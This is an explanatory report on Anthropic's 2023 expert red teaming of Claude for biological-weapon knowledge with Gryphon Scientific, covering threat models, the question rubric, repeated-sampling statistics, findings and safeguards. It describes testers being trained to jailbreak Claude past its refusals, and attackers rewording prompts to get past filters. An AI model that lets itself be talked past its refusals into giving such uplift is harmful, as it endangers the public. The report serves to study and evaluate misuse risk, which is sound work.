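# Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity red teaming with Gryphon Scientific and other outside experts

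## Anthropic, Gryphon Scientific and model testing in early 2023

In the first half of 2023 Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, had outside biosecurity specialists test whether its Claude models could help someone make a biological weapon. Biosecurity is the work of keeping dangerous organisms, and the knowledge needed to misuse them, from people who might do harm. Some of the specialists came from Gryphon Scientific, a small consultancy in Maryland. Anthropic published a summary, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), that July, one day after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the work before a US Senate subcommittee.

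### Anthropic and Claude

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in January 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) described that purpose as developing methods to make AI systems safer and more controllable, and using those methods in Anthropic's own products. On the morning of his Senate appearance, Axios (2023) described Anthropic as slower than its rivals to release anything.

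Anthropic made Claude, its first product, generally available on March 14, 2023, after months of closed trials with partner companies. *Introducing Claude* (2023) presented it as an assistant for writing, summarizing, answering questions and coding, alongside a cheaper and faster version called Claude Instant. Claude worked only with text. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* noted that the launch was somewhat overshadowed by OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 at the same time. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July.

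Claude and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report published with the model on its tests and safeguards, describes how developers make such programs. Developers first train the program on a very large body of internet text until it predicts the next word well. In the process, it learns many facts, including facts about biology. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further to give answers that human raters prefer. Anthropic also used a method it calls constitutional AI, in which the model learns to follow a written set of principles.

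Refusals of dangerous requests come largely from the later training, so a developer can give testers a version without it to see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. A model's output is also partly random, so the same question can produce a sound answer on one try and invented facts on the next. A single alarming or silly reply is therefore weak evidence of what the model can do.

### Red teaming before the Gryphon work

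Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system do harmful things, so that its owner finds the weaknesses before an attacker does. Anthropic had tried this in 2022 with members of the public. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 American crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to talk an AI assistant into behaving badly. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used those choices to train a second model to score replies for harm, then used the scores to build safeguards.

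The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Models fine-tuned on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. It was hard to decide which attacks had succeeded, and reviewers who rated a sample of the transcripts showed only poor to fair agreement. When attacks involved weapons or illicit chemistry, people without training in those fields could not tell whether an answer was dangerous or only sounded dangerous, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know which of their workers had that training. As one remedy, they proposed asking outside organizations that specialize in such subjects to do the red teaming.

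From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 before release, in fields from law and education to nuclear risk, chemistry and biological risk. According to Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, each spent between 10 and 40 hours on it, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. The experts had access to an early, unmitigated GPT-4. In this report, "unmitigated" means tested without some or all of the safeguards that protect the public version. The early GPT-4 had few safety measures, and the safeguards it lacked included the later training against harmful answers.

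On weapons, the GPT-4 testers concluded that the main danger was speed. The model could find obscure public information and present it in a way a non-expert could follow. Lauren Kahn, a security researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who took part, told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, that she had looked for anything that made the system much more dangerous than Google. She did not find GPT-4 very frightening. But nobody had rigorously compared the model with a search engine, so her view and the more worried ones were based on impressions. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, was struck that OpenAI had published an account at all. He told Gaulkin that he could not recall a developer writing up such tests on a real system before.

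Anthropic was not the first to have weapons specialists test a chatbot, but it concentrated the effort, reporting more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts on biology alone. OpenAI published no figure for hours per subject, but an even split of its experts across the 13 fields it listed would give between 40 and 150 hours per field.

### Gryphon Scientific and Rocco Casagrande

Gryphon was the kind of organization that the crowdworker study had called for. *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Rush, 2023), a set of slides by Gryphon's chief scientific officer for an American intelligence research agency, described it as a small consulting company founded in 2005, with offices in Takoma Park, Maryland. Most of its known clients were public bodies. Deloitte, which bought Gryphon's assets in April 2024, lists among them the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the State Department and the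 Defense Threat Reduction Agency, for which Gryphon built a tool to predict how an outbreak would spread from country to country.

Gryphon also had experience weighing the risks of biological knowledge against its benefits. The National Institutes of Health commissioned it to do this for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new properties, as Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection* recounts. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2015) presented a federal advisory board with the plan, which had separate parts for accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. Gryphon later took a somewhat similar approach to AI. By October 2023, according to Rush, it was working with three leading model developers and with governments, and was trying to define "red lines", levels of capability at which the danger of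 misuse would probably outweigh the value to science.

Biological questions written with Gryphon were still in use after the firm ceased to exist. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported results on these questions and included the rubrics, or standards for judging the answers. OpenAI said it chose Gryphon because of the firm's experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work.

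Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's founder, earned a doctorate in biology from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2001. From December 2002 to March 2003 he ran the biological analysis laboratory of the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq. MIT News' *Proof of Iraqi weapons still elusive, U.N. inspector says* covered a talk he gave on his return, in which he used breweries to explain why the job was difficult. Equipment for making beer can also serve a weapons program, so inspectors had to establish whether a brewery really made beer and whether it could contribute to a weapons program, though that capacity would not prove that a weapon existed.

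### Threat models, capability and uplift

Tests of AI models run into a similar gap, and a few terms help to keep its two sides apart.

A threat model describes who might cause harm, the steps they would take, and the knowledge they lack. Testers need one before they can choose their questions, because a trained microbiologist and a beginner lack different knowledge. Anthropic began by working out with the experts which information is dangerous, how separate pieces combine to cause harm, and how accurate a model's answers would have to be, and how often, before they mattered. It called this approach frontier threats red teaming, meaning red teaming by subject experts that focuses on national security risks.

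Capability is what a model can produce when someone questions it, whether or not that helps anyone in practice. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

Suppose a model passes the written exam for professional chefs. The exam measures the model's capability well, but it does not show whether a novice who consults the model will cook a better dinner. The novice may already own a good cookbook with the same recipes, may not know what to ask, or may have trouble judging the heat of a pan, which is hard to explain in writing. Measuring uplift requires an experiment called an uplift trial, which in this case would give some novices the model and others only the cookbook and a search engine, have them all cook the same dinner, and compare the results by taste.

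Capability tests are still a reasonable place to start, because they are quicker and cheaper than a trial and a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will not help an attacker. But a high score does not prove uplift. Casagrande (2023) wrote in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* that his team's red teaming suggested models might be able to supply useful knowledge to an attacker. He added that it could not settle whether the knowledge was enabling by itself, or whether a model was a better source of it than a search engine or a library. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* later measured risk as improvement over existing resources.

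### Timeline and public record

The main events all fall within 2023.

- February: Gryphon started working with developers of language models. Anthropic had made the first approach, according to Casagrande. This was about a month before Claude's public launch.
- Spring: Casagrande briefed White House officials on how chatbots could assist in making biological weapons. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) described the scene, and the chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2024), in *Biological weapons from AI?*, quoted the passage that gives the season. In that version the chatbot behind the demonstration was Claude; in a second account, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), it was ChatGPT.
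- July 21: The White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised internal and external red teaming, with biological risk among the subjects, as WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) sets out.
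- July 25: Amodei testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- July 26: Anthropic published its post on the biology project.
- December 6: Casagrande submitted his written statement to a forum on AI risk convened by Senator Chuck Schumer.

Most of the public record consists of Amodei's testimony, Anthropic's post and Casagrande's statement. All three are short, and each author deliberately withheld detail. Amodei offered senators a private briefing for anything beyond a coarse description, Anthropic called its detailed findings highly sensitive, and Casagrande shared only what he could say publicly. None of them identified which version of Claude the experts tested.

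The available documents also give few details about the people who did the testing. Anthropic's two documents mention only "world-class" or "top" biosecurity experts and do not name Gryphon, whose involvement is known from Casagrande's statement and press reports. Casagrande described his staff as having advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. He did not name the more than 20 experts who joined later Gryphon workshops on misuse. The New York Times reported that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped prepare the White House demonstration, has consulted for Anthropic, but neither Anthropic's documents nor Casagrande's statement identifies him as a tester.

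Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that Anthropic had hired Gryphon for the 150 hours of red teaming. The July post it cited gives the hours but doesn't name the firm, so Gryphon may have supplied all of that time or only part of it. Casagrande's statement also leaves it unclear whether his findings came only from the work for Anthropic. He introduced the red teaming as work for Anthropic but reported the results as findings about "frontier LLMs" in general, and by then his firm had also examined other companies' models.

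## Expert red teaming: how the tests on Claude were run

No single document describes the whole procedure. Anthropic wrote about how it organized the work, Casagrande wrote about the questions his team asked, and the two accounts barely overlap. Anthropic did not mention a fixed list of questions or repeated tries, and Casagrande did not say how many hours the work took or how his staff accessed the model. Combining the accounts assumes that they describe the same project, which is likely because the dates fit and Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Frontier Threats Assessment (2023)* has a copy of Anthropic's post in which the word "experts" links to Gryphon's website.

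The order of the steps comes from a case study Anthropic wrote for *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. The company and the experts first agree on what to look for. The experts then probe the model at length, and finally the company turns the experts' findings into safeguards and repeatable tests.

### The threat model and the rubric

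According to the case study, Anthropic and the experts planned the tests by choosing threat models, identifying the barriers that keep people from carrying out each threat, and choosing diagnostic tasks that would indicate whether a model could get someone past a barrier.

Much of what a chatbot can say about dangerous organisms is also in textbooks, so repeating it changes little. But Amodei told senators that some steps toward a biological attack require specialized knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or on Google. The study tested whether AI systems could supply the knowledge for some of these harder steps.

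Gryphon turned the plan into a rubric. Casagrande described it as several dozen questions about critical gaps in knowledge along the technical pathway, from the choice of an agent to the attack itself. Anthropic's accounts do not mention the rubric.

Testing only one stage of the pathway could make a model look much more or much less dangerous than it is, because an attacker who gets excellent advice on one stage and nonsense on the next still fails. Covering every stage also matters because beginners and trained scientists get stuck at different ones. A fixed list lets testers put the same questions to another model, which they can't do with a free-ranging conversation.

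### Access to the model and training for the experts

Anthropic gave the experts a secure, custom-built interface to Claude without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools, which might have interrupted people who kept asking about weapons. Anthropic did not say whether it had also removed the training that makes Claude refuse dangerous requests. At least some of that training was probably still in place, because the experts had to learn to get around refusals.

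Anthropic taught the experts jailbreaking, which means getting around a model's refusals. Without this training, a virologist new to chatbots might have measured mainly how often Claude declined to answer, and mistaken refusals for ignorance. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes this kind of mistake in a test of social bias. Some of the company's models scored zero, which on that test means no bias, and the staff were optimistic until a colleague asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they were not.

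The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested Anthropic's models for abilities such as copying themselves. It kept some details of its method from the company to protect the integrity of the test. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behavior if it had known what they were trying. Getting a model to perform near its limits is itself a research problem, and most people who know how to do it work at AI companies. For the same reason, in its July post, Anthropic called for specialists in language models to work alongside the subject experts.

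### Why the work took more than 150 hours

Anthropic spread 150 hours of red teaming over six months, work that one person could have done full time in less than four weeks. It advised others to plan on at least 100 hours per subject.

Anthropic wrote for the Frontier Model Forum that a model adds substantially to national security risks only if it gives precise and reliable information across many tasks and subtasks. Checking for that takes much longer than the few minutes needed to find one alarming answer. If the rubric had 40 questions and the experts asked each one ten times, for example, an expert spending ten minutes on each of the 400 answers would need about 67 hours to read and check them. The experts also had to work out the threat models, learn to question Claude, and follow up on anything surprising. Anthropic did not break its total hours down by task, so they may or may not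 include the time Gryphon spent writing the rubric.

Crowdworkers move much faster. In the 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, workers could finish at least two sets of five conversations an hour, or about six minutes per conversation. The researchers did not define "harmful" and let the workers choose the topics. They paid by the set, and some workers saved time by reusing a template, asking for an insult about one group after another. The workers elicited many kinds of bad behavior, which the researchers classified afterward. Anthropic's experts instead started from a particular harm and asked what a model would have to know to contribute to it.

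Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) reported Anthropic's view that knowledgeable people who spend a long time on one threat can find subtle problems that others would miss. Anthropic also said that this approach is hard to scale up, has narrow coverage, and often finds isolated failures that are difficult to fix.

A multiple-choice benchmark is cheaper than either kind of red teaming. The best-known one at the time, Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, covers 57 subjects and gives a model a single accuracy score. Anthropic had found several problems with it. Models may have seen the questions during training, some questions are mislabeled or have no valid answer, and trivial formatting changes, such as writing (1) instead of (A), can change the score by about 5%.

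A more basic problem with testing weapons knowledge by multiple choice is that an attacker does not get a list of possible answers. They have to ask an open question, understand the reply, and think of the next question. A model that can pick the correct option may still be unable to write correct instructions, and with four options it will be right a quarter of the time by guessing. Open questions like Gryphon's are closer to real use, and because Gryphon did not publish them, they were less likely to be in models' training data. But someone who knows the subject has to read each open answer, while a computer can mark a multiple-choice test instantly.

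### Why ten tries per question

A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so the pairs of replies in the 2022 crowdworker study had doubled the chances of catching a harmful one. Gryphon asked every question in the rubric at least ten times.

If a model has the same chance, *p*, of answering a question correctly on every try, and the tries are independent, the chance that all *n* tries are wrong is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one right answer is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a model that is right 10% of the time, a single try will fail to reveal the model's knowledge nine times out of ten. With ten tries, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

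| Chance of a right answer on each try | At least one right in 10 tries | At least one right in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Ten tries are still too few to estimate precisely how often a model answers a question correctly. If all ten answers are wrong, the usual 95% upper bound on the model's true rate of correct answers is the rate at which ten wrong answers in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A model could therefore fail a question ten times in a row and still be right about a quarter of the time. By the same calculation, ten right answers out of ten give a 95% lower bound of about 74%.

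The average over the whole rubric is much more precise than the result for any one question. With 40 questions and ten tries each, the margin of error on the average is at most about five percentage points. Because an expert had to read the answers, ten tries per question was probably a sensible compromise, enough to estimate a model's general level but not to rule out that it knew a particular point.

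Casagrande did not say whether his team varied the wording when repeating questions. If the testers used the same wording every time, they measured the randomness in Claude's answers but not its sensitivity to phrasing, and the MMLU results suggest that phrasing can matter.

An occasional right answer is also less useful to an attacker than to a tester, because an expert can pick the correct reply out of ten conflicting ones, while a beginner may have no way to tell which is right. The difficulty grows when a plan depends on several answers. If a model gets each answer right 90% of the time, the chance that it gets five right on the first try is 59%. At 50% each, the chance is 3%. The threat model therefore had to cover how often a model must be right.

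### Scoring the answers

Casagrande reported the accuracy of the answers, so somebody judged them, but neither he nor Anthropic explained how. He used the word "rubric" only for the questions.

The 2022 crowdworker study shows why the method matters. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.32 when raters scored attack success on a five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's own rating.

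Biologists judging facts should agree more often than crowdworkers judging harm. They could still differ, because Casagrande described the answers as accurate, useful and detailed, and those are separate judgments. For example, an answer may be right in outline but wrong about one essential detail. One expert might pass it as good general guidance, while another might fail it as unusable.

### Comparison with simulated earlier models

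Gryphon also worked with the developers to measure how quickly the models were improving, by testing versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year before the study. Casagrande wrote that this test involved "more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times", and that the earlier versions did significantly worse.

He did not say whether the 10,000 tries were for each question or for all of them together. If 13 questions shared them equally, each got about 770, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points for a model that is right 10% of the time. If each question got 10,000 tries, the margin is about 0.6 points. The total may also cover more than one version of the model, which would leave fewer tries for each. Even so, the estimates are far more precise than ten tries would allow, since one right answer in ten is compatible with any true rate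 from below 1% to about 45%. A large gap between versions is therefore unlikely to be due to luck.

The choice of questions is a bigger concern. The test used more than a dozen questions, apparently a subset of the several dozen in the rubric, and Casagrande did not explain how his team picked them. If the team chose questions the current model answered well, the earlier versions would look worse by comparison than they would on the full list.

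It is also unclear what "simulated" means. The developers might have used smaller models, or copies saved partway through training. Anthropic reported signs that its larger models were more capable in biology, which would fit a comparison by size, but it did not connect that finding to Gryphon's test. The method affects how much readers can infer from the result about the pace of progress. A small model built in 2023 is not equivalent to a model from 2022, because developers may also have changed the training data and methods in between.

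### From expert knowledge to automated tests

Experts probably could not have read all those answers. At one minute each, 10,000 answers would take about 167 hours to read, more than the minimum Anthropic reported for its whole project. If there were 10,000 answers per question, reading them would take more than 2,000 hours. Gryphon and the developers probably scored the answers with a program or had people check only a sample, but Casagrande did not say which.

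One of Anthropic's main aims was to automate the testing. Developers release new models often, and a company can't assemble a team of biosecurity specialists for six months each time. If the experts' questions and standards can be written into a program, the company can run the same test on every new model and compare the results. Anthropic wrote that it had developed quantitative evaluations of this kind during the project, but it did not describe them.

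Gryphon was working on similar tools for several developers. In October 2023, Rush described panels of questions and answers that covered general biology and knowledge related to biological warfare. The firm hoped to use them to assess current models and predict what future ones would be able to do. In December, Casagrande still described the evaluations as a work in progress.

Grading long answers automatically is difficult because it requires the experts' judgment as well as their questions. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes a later attempt by RAND, an American research organization, to have a program score models' answers against rubrics. The program did about as well as human experts in preliminary checks, but RAND cautioned that firm conclusions would require a more rigorous study of the program's accuracy.

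*Challenges in evaluating AI systems* reported that some national security tests require people with security clearances, who may not be free to tell Anthropic what they found. A model could also produce legally controlled information, which might put the testers at legal risk. Anthropic called red teaming "more art than science" and wanted a standard process for comparing models.

### Workshops on other kinds of misuse

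The original rubric covered only the development of a biological weapon. Anthropic later hired Gryphon again to identify other ways people might misuse biology, so that Anthropic could train its models not to help with them. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts and asked them which scenarios they considered dangerous, what gaps in knowledge were preventing those scenarios, and whether a future model might fill the gaps.

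The resulting list went beyond weapons to include damage to ecosystems, harm to an ethnic minority's quality of life, and attacks on the part of the economy that depends on biology. The experts also worried that people could gain access to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, or disrupt the work done there, and that models could reconstruct information removed from sensitive scientific documents.

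The workshops in effect repeated the planning stage for a wider set of threats. They collected expert opinion about what could go wrong but did not measure what any model could do. A developer can still use the resulting list of threats to decide what to test next and which requests its models should refuse. Casagrande's reason for making the list was that a narrow focus on weapons could lead developers to build safeguards that miss other serious harms.

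### What Anthropic and Gryphon did not disclose

Anthropic and Gryphon withheld much of what an outsider would need to repeat the tests or check the results. When Semafor asked about the findings in November 2023, Anthropic declined to comment further. The main gaps are these:

- **The model version.** Amodei told senators that Anthropic had launched Claude 2 "after extensive testing", but he did not say whether that included the biosecurity work. Without the version, nobody can rerun the test on the same system.
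- **The questions.** Neither organization published the rubric or gave the exact number of questions, so outside biologists cannot judge whether they were hard, or whether they dealt with the steps that really hold attackers back.
- **The scores.** Casagrande wrote that the models answered "almost all" questions accurately "at least sometimes", and some critical ones "nearly always". He gave no percentages, either for the rubric or for the comparison with earlier versions. A question that a model got right once in ten tries and one that it got right six times could both count as "sometimes".
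- **The grading.** It is unclear who marked the answers, whether more than one person marked each, and how often they agreed. Nor did Casagrande say whether the graders knew which version of a model had written an answer, which could have influenced them if they expected newer versions to do better.
- **The sampling settings.** Developers can adjust how random a model's output is. At a low setting, ten tries may produce nearly the same answer ten times and add little information.

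## Dangerous knowledge: what the testers found

The experts found that Claude could sometimes answer questions about biological weapons as accurately and in as much detail as a specialist. They also found that the models often made mistakes or invented facts. Anthropic and Casagrande agreed on both points, but each stressed a different one.

### Two accounts of the findings

In its July post, Anthropic wrote that the most capable models of the time could sometimes produce "sophisticated, accurate, useful, and detailed knowledge at an expert level". They did this often in some of the areas the experts studied, but not in most. The day before the post, Amodei had told senators that models could fill in some of the harder steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". In an August interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said the models mostly could not yet supply the key missing pieces. Even when they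 did, he said, they sometimes hallucinated, which he called "the thing that's keeping us safe".

Casagrande's statement in December sounds more alarming. He wrote that the models answered almost all of Gryphon's questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. He also wrote that they gave useful information at every step of the pathway, while Amodei had spoken only of some steps. A few weeks earlier, Casagrande had told Semafor that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science.

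Casagrande's and Anthropic's accounts can both be true. Suppose a model answers a 40-question rubric ten times, and on each try it has a 20% chance of getting each of 30 questions right and a 95% chance on each of the other ten. It will probably answer about 27 of the 30 harder questions correctly at least once, because 1 − 0.8^10 is 89%, and all ten of the easier ones. By Casagrande's measure, the model can answer about 37 of the 40 questions "at least sometimes", even though about 61% of its answers are wrong. Anthropic could fairly describe the same model as giving good answers infrequently in most areas and frequently in others.

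Anthropic and Casagrande also used different standards. Anthropic was describing expert-level answers, while Casagrande's "almost all" refers to accurate ones, so a short, correct answer might meet his standard but not Anthropic's. Amodei's standard, filling in a whole step, was higher still, because a model can correctly answer one question about a step without meeting it.

Anthropic's wording better describes what someone would get by asking the model a question once, while Casagrande's is more informative about what a patient, skilled user might get from it and what a somewhat better model might produce every time.

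In September, Anthropic used the findings to help assess the risk from Claude 2. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defines AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, and puts Claude 2 on the second level. Anthropic estimated that Claude 2 could give some information about catastrophic misuse, but that this added little to what a search engine offers. It estimated that the model could also sometimes give information that is hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the risk much. The rating therefore depended partly on Claude 2 being unreliable, and later models were likely to be more reliable. The policy describes the estimate as "informed by" the red teaming but does not identify Claude 2 as the model the experts tested.

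### Help for scientists and for novices

Casagrande said the models could advise experienced scientists on parts of the pathway that a scientist's formal training doesn't cover. They could also help people with less training make early choices and deal with practical problems in the laboratory. One member of his team, who had done postdoctoral research on a dangerous virus, judged that the models could solve common problems in that work at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

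The troubleshooting result matters to a long-running argument about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programs. She told Semafor that each stage of the work takes different, highly trained experts, and that an AI model can't replicate the hands-on wisdom gained in a laboratory. Amodei agreed that some of the missing pieces are implicit knowledge, such as working out why a procedure failed, but he thought models were starting to supply it.

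Gryphon's finding suggests that models could put some of this knowledge into words. The red teaming did not test whether a novice could use the advice.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Casagrande's "almost all" supports only the claim that models sometimes answer correctly, while his "nearly always" supports the stronger claim that they answer some critical questions reliably. Neither claim shows that users could tell which answers were correct, and neither Casagrande nor Anthropic reported testing this.

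Researchers have since studied this distinction in harmless subjects such as mathematics. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) uses "coverage" for the share of problems on which at least one of many tries is correct, and "precision" for how often someone can identify the correct tries. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) explains that coverage limits how often any method for choosing among answers can succeed. A method reaches that limit only if it picks a right answer whenever the model has produced one.

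In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a small model solved 52% of a set of easy and medium problems when it gave one answer to each. When it gave 16 answers to each, at least one was right for 90% of the problems. Choosing the right one was much harder. The researchers trained a program to do it, and on two harder sets of problems it achieved 29% and 13% of the possible gain over taking the most common answer. Switching to a larger model raised the share of problems with at least one right answer by 2.8 percentage points, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

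*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that even unlimited tries don't guarantee picking out the good answers without other information about their quality. That information could come from the user's own training or from a quick check of the result.

Casagrande found that the models could help experienced scientists with subjects they had never studied. A scientist planning an attack would be least able to spot the models' mistakes in those subjects, and a novice would have the same trouble in almost every subject.

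### A chain of seven answers

Doing harm often takes many accurate answers, so the chance of getting all of them right matters more than the chance of getting any one right.

If an abstract task needs seven pieces of information, and a model independently gets each one right with probability *p*, it gets all seven right with probability *p*^7. That is 48% if the model is 90% accurate on each piece, and less than 1% if it is 50% accurate. The last column of the table gives the result if the user can ask for each piece up to ten times and always recognizes a right answer.

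| Chance of getting each piece right | All seven right, one try each | All seven right, up to ten tries each with perfect recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 48% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 13% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 99% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 5% |

Small improvements in individual answers compound quickly over a chain. Going from 50% to 90% accuracy nearly doubles the chance of getting one piece right, but it makes getting all seven right about 60 times as likely. Recognizing right answers can matter even more. A user who can do that would do better with a model that is right half the time than a user who can't would do with one that is right 99% of the time.

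It also matters when the user finds out about a mistake. Suppose someone has two candidate answers for each of the seven pieces, one right and one wrong. If they can check each piece separately, seven checks are enough. If they learn only at the end whether the whole plan worked, they may have to try up to 2^7, or 128, combinations.

The assumption of independence leaves out several things:

- **Mistakes can cluster.** A model that understands one part of a subject probably understands related parts too. At 90% accuracy per piece, the chance of getting all seven right could be as high as 90%, if the mistakes always occur together, or as low as 30%, if they never do. At 50% accuracy, it could be anywhere from zero to 50%.
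- **The user may know some of the pieces already.** Someone who needs only two of the seven from a model with 50% accuracy has a 25% chance of getting both.
- **Instructions are not results.** Seven correct answers don't guarantee that anyone can carry them out. On the other hand, a small mistake in one of them may do no harm, or the user may notice it in time.

Even if the chances are independent, they need not be equal, and Anthropic reported that Claude was much better in some areas than in others. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each of six pieces right and a 5% chance on the seventh. Its average accuracy is 82%. If it had an 82% chance on every piece, it would have a 25% chance of getting all seven, but its real chance is under 4%. An average score over a whole rubric can therefore hide the one gap that would stop an attacker. A model that improves only in that area can become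 much more dangerous while its average barely changes.

### Earlier versions did worse

Because the simulated earlier versions had done significantly worse, Casagrande concluded that the study came at "a unique time". He wrote that his team would probably have judged the risk to be low a year earlier, because the models did not understand scientific concepts then. He added that models that could truly help someone misuse biology might already be available a year after the study.

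He had better evidence for the first half of this conclusion than for the second. His team had tested stand-ins for the earlier models, but his view of later ones assumed that the improvement would continue. Anthropic assumed something similar when it forecast risk within two to three years.

"Significantly" also gives little idea of the size of the change. If each version gave 10,000 independent answers, a difference of about 1.4 percentage points would be statistically significant by the usual test. Casagrande evidently saw a larger change, since he thought it would have altered his verdict. Without the scores, readers can't tell whether the models went from hopeless to mediocre or from mediocre to good, which would have very different effects on a task that requires a chain of correct answers.

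Later models improved at related tasks. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was approaching human experts on several tests of laboratory knowledge and had surpassed them on one, though it was still worse than experts at interpreting scientific figures. The tests did not use Gryphon's questions, so the results are stronger evidence for the direction of Casagrande's prediction than for its timing.

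### Training Claude to refuse

Anthropic said it had found two ways to reduce the risk, filters and changes in training, and had added both to the public version of Claude by the time of the July post.

The training changes were meant to help the model distinguish harmful uses of biology from harmless ones, because a model that refused every question about infection would be of no use to a nurse or a biology student. Amodei told senators that Anthropic had fine-tuned its models with constitutional AI, focusing on biology, to make them less likely to answer potentially harmful requests.

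Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe the method. It starts with a model that developers have trained only to be helpful, so it will usually go along with a bad request. The training then has two stages:

1. **Critique and revision.** The researchers give the model a request designed to draw out a harmful answer. They ask it to criticize its own answer in light of a written principle, then to rewrite the answer. They can repeat this several times with principles drawn at random. Finally, they fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
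2. **Feedback from an AI.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers use many such choices, together with human judgments of helpfulness, to train a preference model, a program that scores answers. They then train the assistant by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to produce answers that score higher.

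The principles are short and general. An example in a brief explainer from Anthropic (2023) begins with the question of which of two responses is less harmful. Bai and colleagues used only about ten principles instead of the tens of thousands of human labels that such training usually takes. In a comparison that covered general conversation but not biology, crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human feedback.

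Anthropic did not publish the principles or example requests it used for biology in 2023. In January 2026, it replaced its list of standalone principles with a longer document that explains the reasons behind them. It kept a few absolute rules, one of which forbids Claude from giving significant uplift to a biological attack.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei described a weakness of this kind of training. Fine-tuning teaches the model not to produce the underlying knowledge but doesn't remove it, so a user who gets around the refusal may still get the answer. Gryphon's experts had learned to get answers this way.

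### Filters on questions and answers

Anthropic used a classifier, a separate program that scans users' prompts and the model's answers for harmful content and can catch some of what the training misses. Such a classifier typically scores each text, and the developer chooses the score at which the system intervenes. A stricter setting stops more dangerous exchanges but also more harmless ones.

Anthropic claimed only that filters "can make it harder" to collect the many pieces of expert-level information needed to do harm. An imperfect filter might still help. If it misses half of all dangerous answers, and each miss is independent, someone who needs seven pieces would get all of them less than 1% of the time.

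Real attackers would be harder to stop because they can usually tell when a system has blocked them, so they can reword the question and try again. They may not be able to tell when it has given them a wrong answer. A wording that gets one question past the filter may also work for the next, in which case the misses are no longer independent. But repeated attempts are more likely to attract attention. Amodei told senators that Anthropic had built systems to identify and disrupt users trying to break its rules.

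### No figures for the effect

Anthropic wrote that the training changes "meaningfully reduce harmful outputs" and that mitigations could reduce the risks substantially, but it gave no numbers for either claim. Neither Anthropic nor Casagrande described retesting Claude on the rubric with the new safeguards in place, which would have given a direct before-and-after comparison.

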